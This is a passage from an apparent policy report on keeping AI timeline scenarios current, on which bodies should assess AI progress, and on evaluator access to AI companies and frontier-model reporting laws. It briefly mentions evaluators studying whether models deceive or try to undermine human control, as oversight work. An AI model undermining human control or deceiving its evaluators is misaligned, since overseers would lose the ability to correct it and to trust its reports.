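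The owner should also keep a log of what changed and why. GO-Science published a similar log with its 2026 scenarios. It records, for example, that GO-Science lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 to make the scenario represent a slowdown, and raised Transformation Economy's adoption score from 3 to 5 because mass job losses would require more firms to use AI. These changes are mostly decisions about how to design the set of scenarios, but a reader could mistake them for news about AI. A log should separate design changes from changes prompted by new evidence, as in this example for December 2026.

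| Change | Reason | Kind | Policies to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in the central scenario goes from 7 months to 129 days | METR's measurements since 2023 | Evidence | Testing team, statute, retraining scheme |
| Slow scenarios now include AI breakthroughs in mathematics | Proofs of November and December | Evidence | Research funding |
| New scenario with fast progress and slow adoption | The old set had none | Design | Retraining scheme |
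| No change to robots | No new measurements outside factories | Evidence | None |

The log should include mistakes. Benaich (2026) makes predictions each year and later grades them, although the three past predictions mentioned in the launch announcement for *The State of AI Report 2026* were all correct. A government's log would be more useful if it gave misses equal space, because a run of misses in one direction would show the owner which way the scenarios are biased.

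The owner of each scenario should write down in advance what observation would rule it out. For instance, the appliedAI Institute's plateau scenario assumes that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, stay below 50%, but the institute's own latest reading is already 84.6%, so that version can no longer happen. Progress could still stop at the higher level, so the institute should keep a plateau scenario but rewrite it to start from there. Similarly, the fast scenario, Take-Off, begins in 2029. If the best systems still can't reliably finish month-long projects at the end of 2028, the owner should move the start to a later date and keep a fast scenario in the set.

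The owner shouldn't retire a scenario because of a single disputed measurement. When retiring or merging scenarios, they should check which combination of conditions would be lost. A merger like this removed the UK set's scenario in which AI was dangerous but little used.

The owner also needs a list of policies, each with the shortest doubling time at which it would still be ready in time. In the stress test, this threshold was 5.6 months for the original testing team and 8.7 months for the original statute, so both are late at the recent rate. If a new measurement put the doubling time at 3.5 months, the owner could see without another workshop that both would still be late, but would have to move the triggers for starting work. If progress slowed to a doubling every six months, the team would be in time again, and the ministry could stop borrowing staff from other agencies to get it ready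 sooner.

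## Who should run the assessment, and who must act on it?

The owner of an assessment may find that a statute will be two years late, but can't make a department draft it sooner. The owner's influence depends partly on where they work. An office that serves a legislature can criticise ministers in public, while a unit close to ministers is more likely to reach them before they decide. Neither can see much of an AI company's unreleased work unless the company agrees or a law requires it.

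### An office that serves the legislature

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that lawmakers wouldn't have to rely on the president's officials for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. OTA's staff consulted outside panels and set out policy options without choosing between them. They produced about 750 studies, many of which took more than a year.

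Congress closed OTA in 1995 by cutting off its funding. A new Republican majority had promised to shrink the government and began with Congress's own budget, which included about $22 million a year for OTA. Critics complained that its reports arrived too late for the votes they concerned. Some Republicans also distrusted it, partly because it had doubted President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

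The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has taken over part of the job. It tried its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO can inspect agencies' records, and an agency that receives a recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it will do. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. But its technology assessments usually offer policy options, as OTA's did, and agencies don't have to reply to those. A GAO study of AI timelines would need to include formal recommendations for agencies to have to respond.

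GAO is also good at finding out whether an office can do its job. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The count was from February, and the article appeared in October. At the recent rate, AI's time horizon would have grown almost fourfold between those dates, so an auditor this slow is better suited to checking an assessment than to running one.

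### A unit inside government, or an international body

In the UK, GO-Science writes the scenarios and the AI Security Institute supplies much of the technical knowledge. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute recruited leading AI researchers within three months of its founding in 2023. It started with £100 million and was exempt from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. It has broad access to test leading American models, and one of its teams tracks warning signs and briefs senior officials. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and strategic awareness across the institute and its parent ministry.

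But the parent ministry also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. One of its units has up to £500 million to build up national AI, and the UK has negotiated a £31 billion technology deal with the US. Officials who depend on the companies' goodwill for investment and access to models may hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding. GO-Science can ask a department to test a policy, but its scenarios don't oblige the department to change anything.

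An international body such as the OECD can give many countries a common starting point, which is most useful for those without an AI security institute, such as Germany. No single government controls the result, but the OECD can't order a ministry to respond or a company to open its records. Its analysis can also become outdated quickly, as its four paths did.

### What Congress asked of the Pentagon

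The US defence budget law for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. It must analyse how AI might develop into AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist now. It must also consider whether commanders could override such systems.

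The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends in December 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, though the law doesn't require an announcement. They also point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members could easily delegate the work to subordinates with less authority.

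In a letter published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks said that the Pentagon should prepare for both rapid and slow AI progress. He suggested that the committee study whether AI could accelerate its own development and how the US would detect a secret Chinese project. He asked for a briefing within 60 days.

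A defence committee can read classified intelligence and commit military resources, so it is well placed to study defence questions. But it has no authority over hospitals or retraining schemes, and its members would be judging their own departments' plans.

| | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | Access to secrets | Power to get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's office (GAO) | High, while its funding lasts | Broad | Often a year or more | Government records | Written reply to recommendations |
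| Government unit (GO-Science with the AI Security Institute) | Limited | Strong | Weeks for a briefing, years for a new set of scenarios | Leading models, by agreement | Depends on ministers |
| International body (OECD) | High towards any one government | Good | Months | Mostly public evidence | None |
| Defence committee (AI Futures Steering Committee) | Low | Depends on borrowed staff | First report 13 months after the law | Classified intelligence | Strong, but only over the military |

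A government can split the work between two bodies. A unit with technical staff could run the assessment and revise it every quarter, while the legislature's auditor checks once a year how departments responded. The auditor's slowness would matter less in a yearly check, and its oversight would make it harder for the unit to bury a bad result.

### Who gets inside the companies?

The public evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic depends on METR's access to the company's internal data. That access has grown quickly. For an earlier assessment of the company's February risk report, METR's evidence included a version of the report that has five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and written replies to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

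By October, six METR employees had equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as employee-like access, and the company encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

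Even narrow redaction categories can cover what a government most wants to know, as the redactions in METR's November assessment suggest. METR began the assessment in August, before the company announced these terms, so it isn't a perfect test of them. The redactions don't seem to have caused much delay, since METR published a week after its staff finished. But in a more serious dispute, a long argument over redactions could hold up a report almost as effectively as a veto could.

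OpenAI's arrangement gives the company more control. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

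Embedded assessments vary widely in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use.

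Less than three weeks later, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what that scope meant. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

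The public knows about this dispute partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. A government should insist on the same right in any access contract and name someone other than the company to settle disagreements about scope.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that many safety researchers already considered the programme too limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed the choice of groups and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. This view is reasonable, although a company that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

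Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, only free use of its models. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August, so it could probably withstand losing a company's favour, but other evaluators may not be able to. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business includes helping clients adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see or report.

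The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six developers are involved and that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

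None of these agreements gives a foreign ministry the redacted evidence. A government that hosts an AI company could require an unredacted copy for a few officials with security clearance. The Pentagon law similarly provides for a public report and an optional classified annex. Allies without a leading AI company would still depend on what the host government chose to share.

### What the reporting laws require

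California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send that office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule".

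New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

The EU has stronger powers to demand information. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and test the model itself. The EU has also moved to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate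 from these duties.

All three laws concern the dangers of particular models more than the pace of progress. They don't require a company to report regularly what share of its research is done by AI, or how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Incident reports also arrive only after a harm or near miss. California's summaries of internal risk come closest to an early warning, but they go to a state emergency office, which has no reason to tell a British labour ministry that programmers' jobs are changing sooner than expected.

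The EU's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer could use a much better model for its own research in California for months before the AI Office had a clear right to examine it. A short quarterly return from developers would help governments estimate timelines more than a longer safety report would. Each return could give the same few figures: the best internal time horizon, the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, and the training computation used. Companies would object that these figures help their rivals, so the return would probably have to be confidential.

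### Europe's missing assessment

Negele and colleagues examined whether Europe is ready for AGI, which they consider plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They found that Europe isn't adequately prepared on any of three tests: knowing what is happening, having enough influence, and having plans that fit together. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published the study in December 2025, and an almost identical version appeared in May 2026.

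The EU's AI Office has a wider legal mandate than the British institute but started with €46 million, less than half as much. It can't hire or pay as flexibly, and it has no mandate on defence or national security. France's institute covers national security, but it is a consortium of existing bodies, which critics say could lead to rivalry between them.

Europe also has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. At the recent doubling time, that lag would make their time horizon roughly three to seven times shorter. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion of that is new public money. Its planned "gigafactories" for AI computing are due in 2027 or 2028. In a scenario where AI can reliably do month-long projects by mid-2027, most of the gigafactories could easily open after that point.

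The main proposal is for the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally delivered within six months. An author with technical credibility and high political standing would lead a small team, then present the report to the EU's heads of government. It would specify who should carry out each action and by when. Negele and colleagues want this work done before the EU adopts far-reaching policies, because a mistake such as building the wrong data centres could waste hundreds of billions of euros.

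They argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays useful if progress slows. Their own example of the data centres shows that this isn't always true, although it is true of the AI Office's staff. The report should therefore sort its proposals by how easily the EU could pause them. Someone would also need to be responsible for updating the report after publication.

Even a good report might change little. Negele and colleagues model theirs on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the European Commission's president backed. A year later, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, or 11%. Negele and colleagues respond that Draghi changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. That may help with slow reforms, but it wouldn't get a testing team set up by April 2028.

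### From a report to a decision

A duty to reply is the cheapest remedy. Under the UK's Climate Change Act, the government has to answer its independent advisers' yearly progress report in Parliament. A department could similarly have to answer each finding that one of its policies would be late, by giving a new start date or explaining why it accepts the delay. The 180 days that US agencies have for GAO's recommendations would be too long, because the time horizon grows about 2.6-fold in that time. Sixty days would limit the growth to about 1.4-fold.

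CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends pairing scenarios with specific projections that officials can use in decisions. It is harder to give an evasive answer to a projection such as "The statute will be 26 months late if progress continues at the recent rate" than to a general warning such as "regulation may struggle to keep pace".

Budget rules can prevent a reply from having any effect. Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". By 2025, she expected it in 2026. The current budget covers seven years, and so will the next, which starts in 2028. The EU could set aside part of the new budget for AI and agree in advance which measurements would trigger its release. This matters more in the EU than in most countries because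 some of the fiscal decisions need unanimous agreement, so a single government could block emergency money.

Somebody also has to be answerable for the reply. The Pentagon's committee has thirteen named senior officials, any of whom could reasonably expect another to do the work. A government could instead make one minister responsible for each policy in the stress test, with the finance minister answering for any shortage of money. The same US defence law has a useful rule for a separate team that evaluates the Pentagon's AI models. Congress must be briefed on the team's progress within 30 days of each major milestone, so legislators don't have to write to ask whether the team has been set up.

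The evidence that foresight changes decisions is thin. OTA's defenders credited one of its studies with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on government computers, but such claims come from people who wanted to keep the office. GAO's figure of about three-quarters covers all its audits, many of which recommend modest administrative fixes. Negele and colleagues suggest that British expertise helped the UK host the first AI summit and gain access to American models. But the institute and the summit both date from 2023, so the same political interest probably produced both.

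In 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. The National Audit Office later found that the government had finished acting on only eight of them by June 2020, several months after COVID-19 arrived. Officials had identified many of the right problems, but no rule required anyone to fix them by a set date.

No government seems to have published an example of a budget or start date that it changed because of an AI scenario. An auditor could begin to fill that gap by listing every policy that failed a stress test and recording, a year later, whether the responsible minister had brought each one forward, redesigned it or left it alone.
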